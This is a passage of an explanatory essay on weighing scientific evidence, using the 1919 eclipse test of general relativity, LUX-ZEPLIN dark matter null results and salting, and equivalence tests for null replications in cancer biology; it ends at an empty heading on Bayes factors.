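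Dyson sent Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin to Sobral in Brazil. They took a wide-field "astrographic" telescope and, as a backup, a smaller one with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington, director of the Cambridge Observatory, took another astrographic telescope to the island of Principe, off West Africa, where cloud spoiled all but two of his sixteen photographic plates. Each team then compared its eclipse plates with plates of the same stars taken at night.

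| Plates | Usable plates | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Probable error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Principe | 2 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 | not given | not given |

Astronomers of the time reported a "probable error", the size that half of all errors fall below. In *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) convert it to the standard error by multiplying by 1.48, which is valid if errors follow the bell curve.

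### How strongly the 4-inch plates favour Einstein

For the 4-inch plates, the likelihood ratio for Einstein's value against the Newtonian one is

exp{[(1.98 − 0.87)² − (1.98 − 1.75)²] / (2 × 0.18²)} = exp(18.2),

or about 80 million to 1. Nobody should take this number literally. It assumes that the bell curve still holds six standard errors from its centre and that the telescope had no hidden fault. If the true standard error was twice as large, the ratio falls to about 95 to 1, which is still strong evidence. The Principe plates alone give a ratio of only 3.7 to 1.

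The result should have changed Dyson's mind much more than Eddington's, although they co-wrote the report. Eddington was already convinced of the theory. Dyson was sceptical, and wrote in March 1920 that the result was "contrary to my expectations". Suppose, using invented priors, that Eddington gave Einstein's value a probability of 90%, that Dyson gave it 10%, and that both accepted the cautious ratio of 95. Eddington should then have moved to 99.9% and Dyson to 91%.

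The ratio compares only two values, so the plates would equally support any other theory that predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, or any other cause of bending that size. Dyson and colleagues considered one such cause, refraction by gas around the Sun. They calculated that at a height of one solar radius the gas would have to bend light as strongly as air at about 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, which they thought was out of the question. They also checked that the shifts of the seven stars shrank with distance from the Sun roughly as a gravitational effect should.

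### The blurred plates

The astrographic telescope should have been the better of the two at Sobral, because it recorded up to twelve stars and the other recorded seven. But when the observers developed four of its plates at three in the morning on 30 May, the stars were out of focus, and they noted that "it seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates". They blamed the Sun's heat for distorting the mirror that fed light into the telescope. By July the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it.

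Poor focus makes it hard to separate the bending of light from a change in the telescope's magnification. Both move the stars outward on the plate. Bending moves the stars nearest the Sun the most, while a change in magnification moves the farthest stars the most, so accurate positions for many stars can separate the two. The Greenwich team measured the blurred plates in only one direction, north–south, and from the five brightest stars obtained

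α + 0.24e = 0.0435.

Here α is the deflection at a fixed distance from the Sun and e is the change in magnification, both in turns of the measuring screw. One equation cannot determine both. The team estimated from the same plates that e was 0.082, which makes α 0.024, or 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. If e was 0.020, the amount that the atmosphere and the Earth's motion alone would produce, α is 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds at the edge.

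Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, explains why this made the lower figure hard to believe. The plates supported Newton only if the telescope's magnification had changed unexpectedly during the eclipse, which would have made the telescope unreliable. If it had only lost focus, the plates agreed better with Einstein.

How much the blurred plates should count against Einstein depends on their standard error, which the 1920 report did not give. The table below uses 0.93 as their result and compares three possible standard errors.

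| Standard error assumed | Source of the figure | Blurred plates alone | Combined with the 4-inch plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Scatter in Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody's new fit | 1.5 to 1 for Newton | 53 million to 1 for Einstein |
| 0.48 | Earman and Glymour, 1980 | 4.3 to 1 for Newton | 19 million to 1 for Einstein |
| 0.11 | Scatter of the 18 original values (0.47), divided by √18 | about 700 billion to 1 for Newton | about 8,500 to 1 for Newton |

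Including the blurred plates makes little difference with either of the larger errors but reverses the verdict with the smallest. Dividing by √18 would be correct if the 18 values had independent errors. But the two Sobral telescopes would then disagree by about five standard errors, so at least one of them must have had a fault that did not show up in the scatter of its values. A change of magnification common to all the plates would be such a fault, because averaging does not remove it. The observers had reason to suspect the astrographic telescope before anyone measured the star positions.

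### Did Eddington's expectations decide which plates to use?

The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour made the charge in 1980, writing that Dyson and Eddington "threw out a good part of the data and ignored the discrepancies". They argued that the blurred plates deserved about as much weight as those from Principe, and that Eddington had shown bias by keeping his own plates and playing down the others. He believed in the theory, and as a pacifist he hoped that a British confirmation of a German's work would help reconcile the two countries' scientists after the war. Later books repeated the charge more crudely, and by 2007 an online reviewer of one of them had called Eddington a "dab hand at faking results".

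Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that Earman and Glymour made a statistical mistake by comparing 0.48, the scatter among individual values from the blurred plates, with 0.45, the total uncertainty of the Principe average. The corresponding scatter at Principe was only 0.22. They are right about the mistake, but correcting it does not by itself justify the 1919 analysis. The error of an average is usually calculated by dividing the scatter by the square root of the number of values, which for the blurred plates gives 0.11 and would have favored Newton's prediction. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody's own figure of 0.90 is also a scatter, and they admit that there is no model-independent way to convert it into an error for the average. The case for setting the blurred plates aside therefore depends on the fault in the telescope.

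The strongest evidence against the charge of bias comes from letters. *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007) shows that Dyson's staff measured the Sobral plates at Greenwich, while Eddington worked on his own plates in Cambridge. On 3 October 1919 Eddington thanked Dyson for the news that the 4-inch plates gave the full deflection. He wrote that he was glad "not only because of theory", but because he could not reconcile his own plates with the half deflection. He would hardly have written this if he had taken part in the Greenwich analysis. It was almost certainly Dyson who decided to reject the blurred plates, and he did not expect Einstein to be right.

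In his first draft, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83, very close to Einstein's value of 1.75. Eddington objected, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He thought the two results plainly disagreed and that it was arbitrary to combine them to get better agreement. Leaving out the blurred plates thus moved the published Sobral figure farther from Einstein's value.

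Eddington's expectations are more of a worry at Principe. With only five stars on each of two plates, he could not measure the deflection and the magnification together. He took the magnification from night-time plates of a different group of stars, a method he had previously thought too risky, and defended the change by saying that the island's temperature had barely varied. An error of one part in 10,000 in the magnification would have shifted his answer by 0.68 arcseconds. He also ignored a third plate, which gave about 2.9 arcseconds with a probable error of nearly 0.9. *Not Only Because of Theory* concedes that someone less eager for a result might have discarded all the Principe data. Discarding it would weaken the case for Einstein by a factor of only 3.7.

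In 1979, staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the surviving Sobral plates, made in both directions with a modern machine. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds and the blurred plates 1.55 ± 0.34. The new figures for the blurred plates favour Einstein by about 6 to 1. The 1.55 is close to the 1.52 that Dyson got by assuming no unexpected change in magnification. This supports his decision, though he could not have known it in 1919.

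The people who remeasured the plates also knew what answer to expect. The physicist Dennis Sciama suspected in 1969 that eclipse results would have varied more if the observers had not known the "right" value. Some physicists now guard against this with blind analysis, which hides the answer until they have fixed their methods. In 1919 the best available check was to observe another eclipse. American astronomers did so from Australia in 1922, and their results agreed with those of 1919. Dyson accepted only then that no hidden fault had spoiled the original measurement.

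### Mercury's orbit, a fact known in advance

Before general relativity, astronomers already knew that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. On 18 November 1915 Einstein showed that his theory adds 43 arcseconds per century to the Newtonian figure, within the 45 ± 5 that observations at the time required. He published this calculation along with his new prediction for starlight, which nobody would measure for another four years.

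On the numbers alone, Mercury is a more impressive success for Einstein's theory than the eclipse. The observed excess was nine standard errors from zero and less than half a standard error from Einstein's value. But astronomers had been trying for decades to explain the excess within Newton's theory, for example by unseen matter near the Sun. They could adjust the amount of matter to fit, so zero was not the only alternative to Einstein's value.

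A successful prediction does not prove that a theory is true, since false theories have also made successful predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at its centre, as an example. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, therefore went too far when he argued that a theory that foretold something surprising had to be true because luck could not explain its success.

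Karl Popper argued more carefully that a success should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory one would have expected something incompatible with it. In the terms used here, the result must be improbable if the theory is false. He thought that Freud's psychology and Marx's theory of history could explain anything after the event, so nothing could count against them. Relativity could be refuted because it predicted a specific figure in advance. The deflection of starlight passes Popper's test easily, because someone who trusted Newton would have expected 0.87 arcseconds or nothing. Popper thought scientists could tentatively accept a theory that passed until it failed a test, but he did not think passing made it probable.

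Popper's rule also seems to make Mercury's orbit worthless as evidence, since everyone already knew the answer. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact's value as evidence depends on whether the theorist used it to build the theory, not on when anyone discovered it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses the same distinction and counts Mercury's orbit as a prediction, because it seemingly played no part in the construction of general relativity. It is hard to be sure that any fact a theorist knew played no part. Einstein knew the figure for Mercury and could have rejected equations that didn't match it.

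### Does it matter which came first?

John Stuart Mill disagreed with Whewell. He wrote that successful predictions were well suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists gave them any special weight. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes, a probability theorist as well as an economist, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believed in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, whereas someone who proposes one afterwards may have no reason except that it fits. In his view, the first hypothesis is better supported because of that earlier reason, regardless of when it was proposed.

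The likelihood ratio supports Keynes, because it does not depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis. Bad weather and the war prevented astronomers from measuring the deflection before 1915. If an expedition in 1914 had found 1.98, critics could have suspected Einstein of doubling his prediction to match. But the equations of general relativity would still have implied 1.75, and anyone able to follow the derivation could have checked that it left no room for adjustment.

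Room for adjustment does change the calculation. Suppose a rival theory held that gravity bends light by some amount between 0 and 3.5 arcseconds, with every value equally likely, and its supporters set the amount at 1.98 after seeing the 4-inch plates. The adjusted theory fits the plates perfectly, and a comparison using only that value favours it over Einstein's by about 2.3 to 1. But its supporters had spread their probability over the whole range before the eclipse, and a comparison that takes this into account favours Einstein's theory by about 3.4 to 1. Colin Howson used this sort of reasoning to defend Keynes, arguing that a theory with a setting fixed by the data is more specific than the same theory with the setting left open, so its prior probability has to be lower.

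Patrick Maher's best-known example, from 1988, suggests that it matters whether a hypothesis comes before or after the evidence. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same hypothesis about the 100 tosses, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last one. Maher's explanation is that the second person's correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method, while the first person only recited results already seen. Even if only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, a reliable method would still be a far better explanation than luck, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

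Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. It then hardly matters which person one asks, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Maher's case therefore depends on our not knowing how the second person predicted the tosses. Successful prediction is useful as a sign of a good method only when we cannot inspect the method directly. Einstein published his derivation, so physicists did not have to infer from his success that his method was good.

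Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) identify a different hidden defect, overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a theorist who adjusts a theory until it matches every data point has fitted the errors too, which makes the theory worse at predicting new data. A successful prediction is evidence that this has not happened. When the theories themselves are open to inspection, scientists can check for overfitting with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

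log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities. For the 4-inch plates, the rival theory with an adjustable deflection gains 0.82 over Einstein's by fitting perfectly and loses 1 for its adjustable quantity, so it comes out slightly behind. Once scientists have the scores, Hitchcock and Sober say, they learn nothing more from knowing who predicted and who accommodated.

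Some philosophers went much further and held that a fact gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such a fact never had a chance of refuting the theory. Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets 620 black ones. They then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. Although this hypothesis was made to fit the draws, they support it very well.

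Deborah Mayo found the mistake in Giere's argument. A hypothesis built to fit the data will fit whatever the data turn out to be, but it doesn't follow that it will fit whether or not it is true. If the urn really contained 30% black tickets, 1,000 draws would almost never lead anyone to propose 59–65%. Mayo applied the same reasoning to the eclipse. Dyson's team concluded from the plates that heat had distorted the mirror, and she thinks this inference was legitimate because the evidence would have been unlikely if the mirror had been sound. Robert Hudson replied that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that explanation. The note of 30 May supports Mayo on the loss of focus, but it doesn't show whether the magnification changed, and the choice between 0.93 and 1.52 depended on that.

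Dellsén argues that accommodation has its own advantage. If scientists collect data and someone then designs a hypothesis to fit them, the scientists are less likely to have manipulated or invented the data to support that hypothesis. The data are therefore more likely to be accurate, which makes the hypothesis more probable. He does not deny that prediction has advantages too.

His argument describes the 1919 dispute very well. Eddington measured his plates knowing that a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds would vindicate a theory he admired, while the astronomers who recorded Mercury's positions in the nineteenth century could not have favoured a theory that did not exist. But the Mercury data are protected by being older than the theory, whether or not Einstein used them to build it. If he did not, they have the advantages of both kinds of evidence, because neither the theory nor the data were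 fitted to the other.

### Could the result have come out otherwise?

A result that matches a theory's prediction is not evidence for the theory if the analysts would have reported it whatever the truth was. The likelihood ratio accounts for this only if the probability of the result under the rival theory includes the chance that the analysts would have steered towards the answer they expected. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the 1919 team would have reported roughly 1.75 arcseconds even if Newton had been right. The likelihood ratio could then be at most 100 to 1, not the calculated 80 million to 1.

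For the 4-inch plates, that chance seems small. Dyson did not expect Einstein's value, his staff used the method they had planned, and the figure they published was higher than the prediction. They also published the result from the other telescope at Sobral, which was close to the Newtonian value. Eddington's Principe result is weaker in this respect because he chose his method after seeing how little usable data the clouds had left him, and he knew which answer he wanted. The decision to set aside the blurred plates is an intermediate case, because the observers doubted them before measuring them but Dyson rejected them only after he had seen the result. If Dyson had written down in advance what would disqualify a plate, as researchers who preregister their studies now do, Earman and Glymour would have had much less to question.

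General relativity's third test was more vulnerable to expectations. The theory implies that light leaving the Sun should be slightly redder than the same light produced on Earth. In 1919 the evidence was against this. The astrophysicist Charles St. John had looked for the shift and not found it, and Dyson and colleagues admitted that the theory would need considerable changes if that result was final. According to Earman and Glymour, the success of the eclipse expeditions prompted St. John and other sceptics to change their minds. If so, their new view was much weaker evidence for Einstein's theory than an independent measurement would have been, because it rested partly on the eclipse result. Physicists did not establish the redshift unambiguously until the 1960s.

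## The LUX-ZEPLIN search, which found no dark matter but did find expected neutrinos

Physicists who search for dark matter particles do not know how large an effect to look for, unlike Michelson and Morley and the eclipse astronomers. Dark matter is invisible material that makes up roughly 85% of the mass in the universe, and astronomers infer its existence from its gravity. A leading candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, but theory does not fix its mass or how often it should collide with ordinary atoms.

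LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) has run since 2021 nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. It is the most sensitive detector yet built for WIMPs more than about ten times as heavy as a proton. Searches of its data in 2024 and 2025 found no WIMPs. The 2025 search did find faint signals from solar neutrinos, as expected. In September 2026, the LZ team reported a single collision that nobody has explained.

### How the detector works

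LZ contains 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, seven of them in its active part. A particle that hits a xenon atom produces a flash of light and knocks some electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons up into a thin layer of xenon gas, where they produce a second flash. The delay between the flashes gives the depth of the collision, and the pattern of the second flash on the sensors gives its horizontal position.

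Most radioactivity strikes an atom's electrons, whereas a WIMP should strike the nucleus. A collision with the nucleus frees fewer electrons for the same initial flash, so the two flashes together show which kind of collision took place. Neutrons also hit nuclei, but the detectors around the xenon catch about 92% of them. The team searches only the inner five tonnes or so of xenon, because stray radioactivity is worst near the walls.

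Physicists express how readily a WIMP interacts as a cross-section, the effective target area that a single proton or neutron presents to it. An exclusion limit is the largest cross-section that the data do not reject at a stated confidence level, and physicists calculate one for each possible mass. The simplest case is a detector with no background that records nothing. If a given cross-section would produce μ collisions on average, the probability of seeing none is

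e^(−μ),

which is 10% when μ is 2.3. The 90% limit is therefore the cross-section that would have produced 2.3 collisions on average. LZ has some background, so its team fits models with and without dark matter to the data, but a limit means the same thing.

A null result is weaker evidence against smaller cross-sections, and the limit does not sharply divide possible values from impossible ones. In the simple case, a cross-section three times the limit would have given a null only 0.1% of the time, so the null is strong evidence against it. It is almost no evidence against a cross-section a tenth of the limit, which would have given a null 79% of the time.

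### The null results of 2024 and 2025

*Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reported the search for heavier WIMPs. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025) reported the search for lighter particles. Exposure is the mass of xenon multiplied by the time the team watched it. A proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV.

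| Search | Exposure (tonne-years) | Days of data | Masses covered (GeV) | 90% limit on the cross-section (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalbers and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 280 | 9 to 100,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴⁸ at 36 GeV, the tightest |
| Akerib and colleagues, 2025 | 5.7 | 417 | 3 to 9 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴² at 3 GeV, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁶ at 9 GeV |

The limit is a million times looser at 3 GeV than at 36 GeV. A light particle can't push a heavy xenon nucleus hard, so most of its collisions would be too faint to register. The limit also loosens for very heavy particles, because the same mass of dark matter would contain fewer of them.

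These figures apply if a WIMP interacts with all the protons and neutrons in a nucleus together. If the force depends on their spin instead, most of their contributions cancel, and the limit for neutrons at 9 GeV is about 150,000 times looser. Every limit would also be twice as loose if there were half as much dark matter near the Earth as physicists assume.

### Updating on an unsuccessful search

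Let p be the prior probability that WIMPs exist and d the probability that the search would have found them if they do. If the search cannot raise a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they exist after a null as

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the particle has a 50% prior probability of existing, and the experiment has a 60% chance of detecting it if it exists, a null result lowers that probability to 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. The particle's existence is still a serious possibility.

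The 60% is hard to derive. The LZ team can use the exposure and the detector's response to calculate the chance of detecting a particle of known mass and cross-section. But a figure for WIMPs in general requires averaging that chance over every mass and cross-section a WIMP might have, weighting each by how probable it seemed beforehand.

Suppose four physicists all give WIMPs a prior of 50% and agree that a WIMP would have a mass of 36 GeV. For simplicity, assume that LZ would have detected WIMPs if their cross-section were above its limit, but not if it were below.

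| Range of cross-sections considered (cm²) | How the physicist spreads the probability | Chance of detection | Posterior after the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴⁸ to 10⁻⁴⁵ | equally over each power of ten | 89% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁵ | equally over each power of ten | 54% | 32% |
| 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁵ | equally over each power of ten | 18% | 45% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁵ | equally over the cross-section itself | 99.8% | 0.2% |

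The physicists on the second and fourth rows consider the same range, but one ends at 32% and the other at 0.2%. The lower figure comes from spreading probability equally over the cross-section itself, which puts 90% of the probability in the top power of ten, where LZ would certainly have seen something. Most physicists would find that prior odd for a quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown, but the data cannot show that it is wrong. The assumed mass also affects the result. At a cross-section of 10⁻⁴⁶ cm², LZ has firmly excluded a WIMP of 36 GeV but has barely tested one of 3 GeV.

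Repeating a search with the same sensitivity would hardly change these posteriors, because the first null result already removed most of the probability that such a search can test. Only a more sensitive search would change them much. Berkeley Lab (2025), which manages LZ, quotes a physicist as saying that the detector is over 3 million times more sensitive than those in use when the physicist's career began. Someone who started at 50% at that time, with the probability spread equally over the next ten powers of ten in sensitivity, should now be at about 26%. If they had spread it over twenty, they should now be at about 40%.

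Physicists who know the same limits can therefore still disagree about WIMPs. Akerib and colleagues still call them "highly motivated" candidates for masses from a few GeV into the thousands. *A possible interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN recoil event in the 2HD+a scenario* (2026) instead treats the loss of large regions of the simplest models as a reason to study less conventional ones, such as those with forces that grow with the momentum of the collision. These positions are compatible, since a null result that makes the simplest WIMPs less probable gives the other kinds a larger share of the remaining probability for WIMPs. But if theorists can always move to a kind of WIMP that the detectors would have missed, no null result will be strong evidence against WIMPs as a whole. The priors have to include those alternatives from the beginning, as the third physicist's does, and someone with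 such a prior can't also claim that the next detector is likely to find WIMPs.

### The expected neutrinos

The 2025 search covered collisions with energies of 1 to 6 keV, near the lowest that LZ can detect. At these energies the detector also responds to neutrinos from the decay of boron-8 in the Sun. These neutrinos occasionally bounce off a whole xenon nucleus, a process physicists first observed in 2017 with other nuclei.

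Akerib and colleagues expected 20.6 neutrino events and 6.6 accidental events, in which an unrelated first and second flash happen to occur close together. They could check the accidental rate because some of these pairs are separated by more time than any electron could take to cross the xenon, so no single collision could have produced them.

The team found 19 events. If all of them had been accidental, a count that high would occur about once in 16,000 such searches. After also considering the size of the flashes, the team rejected the hypothesis of no neutrinos at 4.5 sigma, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 in a million. Two rival detectors, PandaX-4T in China and XENONnT in Italy, had earlier recorded hints below 3 sigma.

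LZ's detection of solar neutrinos should hardly have changed anyone's belief that they exist. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada had already measured neutrinos from the decay of boron-8 in the Sun, and someone who was 99.9% sure they exist could become at most 0.1 percentage points more sure. If LZ had seen none, physicists would have suspected a problem with the detector rather than doubted that the Sun produces them.

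For the same reason, the signal is good evidence that the detector registers faint collisions. If it does, as the LZ team believes, it should have recorded about 27 events on average, compared with about 7 if it doesn't. A count of 19 is roughly 550 times more probable in the first case. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that LZ couldn't detect collisions at these energies should lower that to about 0.02%. That makes a null result from the same data much harder to dismiss as a failed experiment.

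This matters most for dark matter particles of about 5.5 GeV, whose collisions would look almost exactly like those of boron-8 neutrinos. The team had calibrated the detector by firing neutrons at the xenon, but those data constrain its response poorly below about 2.5 keV, and the neutrino collisions that LZ detects deposit only 1.5 keV on average.

The check is rough, though. It rules out a detector that registers no neutrinos, but not one that is somewhat less sensitive than the team thinks. With the number of neutrinos left free, the best fit was 12.3, with an uncertainty of +7.0 and −5.4. That range runs from about a third to nine-tenths of the predicted 20.6. On the total count alone, a detector that registers 60% of the predicted neutrinos is favoured by 4 to 1 over one that registers all of them. The team's uncertainty about the prediction is large enough to cover the shortfall, and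 the same uncertainty enters the calculation of the dark matter limits.

The resemblance also makes dark matter harder to find. A few collisions from a 5.5 GeV particle could go unnoticed among those from neutrinos, a background physicists call the "neutrino fog". Ann Wang, who co-led the analysis, explains in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *LZ Sets a World's Best in the Hunt for Galactic Dark Matter* that the fog affects only searches for light particles. For a particle 100 times as heavy as a proton, neutrinos are still far from a significant background.

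### Blind analysis and planted signals

Researchers who know what answer to expect tend to look for mistakes when a result seems wrong and to stop looking when it seems right. Every correction they make may be legitimate, yet the published results will lean towards what they expected. In the 1920s, physicists looked for mistakes in Miller's ether wind result because it seemed wrong to them.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued for blind analysis as a remedy in *Nature* in 2015. They said researchers in other fields should also finish their analytical decisions and find the bugs in their programs before they see the results. One method is to add a secret number to the data and subtract it at the end. Another is to keep analysts from looking at the region where a signal would appear.

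Searches for rare events need such protection because a single decision can greatly change the result. If a detector has no background, seeing no events excludes any cross-section that would give more than 2.3 collisions on average, while seeing one event raises that figure to 3.9. An analyst who finds a reason to discard one genuine candidate therefore makes the limit about 40% tighter.

The LZ team lets its analysts see the data but plants fake events among the real ones, a practice called "salting". Each fake combines a first flash and a second flash from separate calibration runs, and the team inserts the pair into the raw data. Matthew Szydagis (2026), a member of the collaboration, explained in a conference talk that they set the number of fakes to match the chance variation in the expected count, and reveal them only after making all final decisions. An analyst therefore can't tell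 from the total whether there are any fakes. Analysts hoping for a discovery know that a promising event may be artificial, while discarding events to get a clean null risks being caught removing a planted signal.

The 2024 search had eight fake signals. For the 2025 search, the team expected an average of 1.75 to reach the final data. There was one, and it passed every selection. Fakes test less of the experiment than neutrinos do. A fake is made from recorded flashes, so it shows whether the software and the selection rules would keep a real signal, but no particle had to hit a nucleus to produce it. A neutrino signal tests the xenon and the sensors along with the analysis.

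Salting also gives only weak protection against bias towards an expected neutrino signal. The analysts knew to expect roughly 20 neutrinos, and one or two fake events would not have hidden a signal of that size. But if they had steered the analysis towards the prediction, the result would probably have been close to it. Instead, they found fewer neutrinos than predicted and published a significance of 4.5 sigma, where they had expected 6.7.

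### One unexplained event

The LZ team searched the data from March 2023 to April 2024 for the low-energy collisions that the simplest WIMPs would cause. They then searched the same 220 days for collisions of up to about 270 keV, which other kinds of WIMP could produce. They found one, from 16 June 2023. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) gives its energy as 248 keV, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 23 keV each. The team announced it on 1 September 2026 without claiming a discovery, and Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues (2026) published the analysis that December in *Search for dark matter particle interactions*.

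For the best-fitting kind of dark matter, the event has a significance of 3.4 sigma, or about 1 in 3,000. But the team had tried many masses and interactions, and each one made a coincidental match more likely. Accounting for this reduces the significance to 2.6 sigma, or about 1 in 200. Particle physicists normally require 5 sigma, or about 1 in 3.5 million, before they announce a discovery.

Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) wrongly describes 2.6 sigma as a chance of about 0.5% that known backgrounds could explain the event. The 0.5% is a p-value, the probability of a result this striking if there are only known backgrounds. In *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, the cosmology blogger telescoper (2026) makes the related point that an event unlikely to be background is not necessarily likely to be a WIMP.

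Suppose someone had given a 1% prior to a kind of dark matter that would produce such a result half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.005, or 100, and the posterior is about 50%. With a prior of 0.1%, the posterior is about 9%. Even these figures are too high, because they leave out backgrounds that nobody has thought of. Aaron Manalaysay of Berkeley Lab, quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, said that outliers usually turn out to be background on closer inspection. He called this one the first he had seen that "appears valid in every way", but his colleagues are still looking for a mechanism they might have missed. Zhang Mengran (2026) recalls in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that an earlier experiment, XENON1T in Italy, reported signs of an unknown particle that later measurements did not confirm.

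LZ's earlier null result limits what the event could be. The simplest WIMPs should produce far more low-energy collisions than high-energy ones, and the team had found no excess of low-energy collisions in the same data. According to *One Event, Two Frontiers* (2026), null results from the Large Hadron Collider also rule out most explanations in which the particle simply bounces off the nucleus, for masses below about 1,000 GeV. That conclusion depends on an approximation that may fail at the collider's energies.

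Theorists have proposed many other explanations. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites at least thirteen papers from September alone, with proposals that include disappearing neutrons and dark matter sped up by cosmic rays. Theorists built these models to fit a single event, so the fit is little evidence for any of them.

More data will provide a better test, and Zhang reports that LZ has already collected at least three times as much as this analysis used. If such events occur once per 220 days on average, a new data set three times as large would contain three on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time. But a single event gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate is a third of that, the new data would contain none 37% of the time, so finding none would not settle the question.

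## Null results in cancer biology, tested a second time

The LUX-ZEPLIN team can calculate how many collisions a given kind of particle would have caused, so physicists know which particles a null result excludes. Biologists seldom have a theory exact enough for such calculations. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated laboratory experiments from published cancer papers, included 15 effects that the original papers had reported as null. One of its criteria for a successful replication of these effects was that neither the original result nor the new one be statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 met it.

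Pawel and colleagues reanalysed the 15 pairs of results with two methods that measure evidence for the absence of an effect. Four pairs passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. One pair passed the Bayes factor test, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predicted the data. No pair passed both, because the two methods test different claims.

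### Non-significant both times

Two non-significant results can be almost worthless as evidence of no effect. If each study has 20% power, two null results have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 in favour of no effect, compared with about 23 if each has 80% power. The criterion treats both cases as equally successful, and a team could nearly always meet it by running a very small replication.

Two of the 15 pairs show the difference. The project reported its results as standardised mean differences, which are the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual measurements. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An experiment by Dawson and colleagues (2011) and its replication both gave large estimates, but the samples were too small for either to reach significance. An experiment by Goetz and colleagues (2011) and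 its replication gave much smaller estimates from larger samples. Both pairs count as successes under the criterion, though only the second looks like evidence of little or no effect.

One of the journal's reviewers called the criticism "a little bit uncharitable", because the project had used five criteria for null results and non-significance was only one. Pawel and colleagues replied that they had discussed all five. The other four gave similar counts, between 10 and 12 out of 15, and they don't solve the problem. Three of them check whether the two estimates agree, which they easily do when both are very uncertain. The fourth checks whether the pooled result is non-significant, which applies the original criterion to a larger sample.

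### How an equivalence test works

In a significance test, researchers assume there is no effect and check whether the data contradict that assumption. In an equivalence test, they assume the effect is large enough to matter, so they need data that contradict this before they can report a negligible effect. A small or noisy study usually won't provide such data.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, imagine a school district testing a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.20 standard deviations would not justify the cost. Suppose two such trials each estimate a gain of 0.05. Trial A has 400 pupils and a standard error of 0.10, and trial B has 1,600 pupils and a standard error of 0.05. Neither result is significant (p = 0.62 and p = 0.32).

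The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Assume that the true effect is 0.20. Trial A's estimate is 0.15 below that, or 1.5 standard errors, and an estimate at least that low would occur 6.7% of the time.
2. Assume that the true effect is −0.20, a harm of the same size. Trial A's estimate is 2.5 standard errors above that, and an estimate at least that high would occur 0.6% of the time.
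3. Take the larger of the two probabilities as the p-value of the equivalence test. If it is below 5%, the data rule out effects of 0.20 or more in both directions.

Trial A narrowly fails, at 6.7%. In trial B the estimate is 3 standard errors below 0.20 and 5 above −0.20. The larger probability is therefore 0.13%, and the trial passes easily.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20 gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Trial A's interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, slightly past the upper limit, so the trial is inconclusive. Trial B's runs from −0.03 to 0.13, which is within the limits. Only trial B shows that any gain from the app is too small to pay for, even though trial A has the higher ordinary p-value, which many readers would take as better evidence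 that the app does nothing.

Pawel and colleagues count a null result as replicated only if both the original study and the replication pass an equivalence test at the 5% level. If the true effect is large enough to matter, two independent studies will both pass at most 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), whereas requiring only that both results be non-significant sets no such limit.

### How a Bayes factor works

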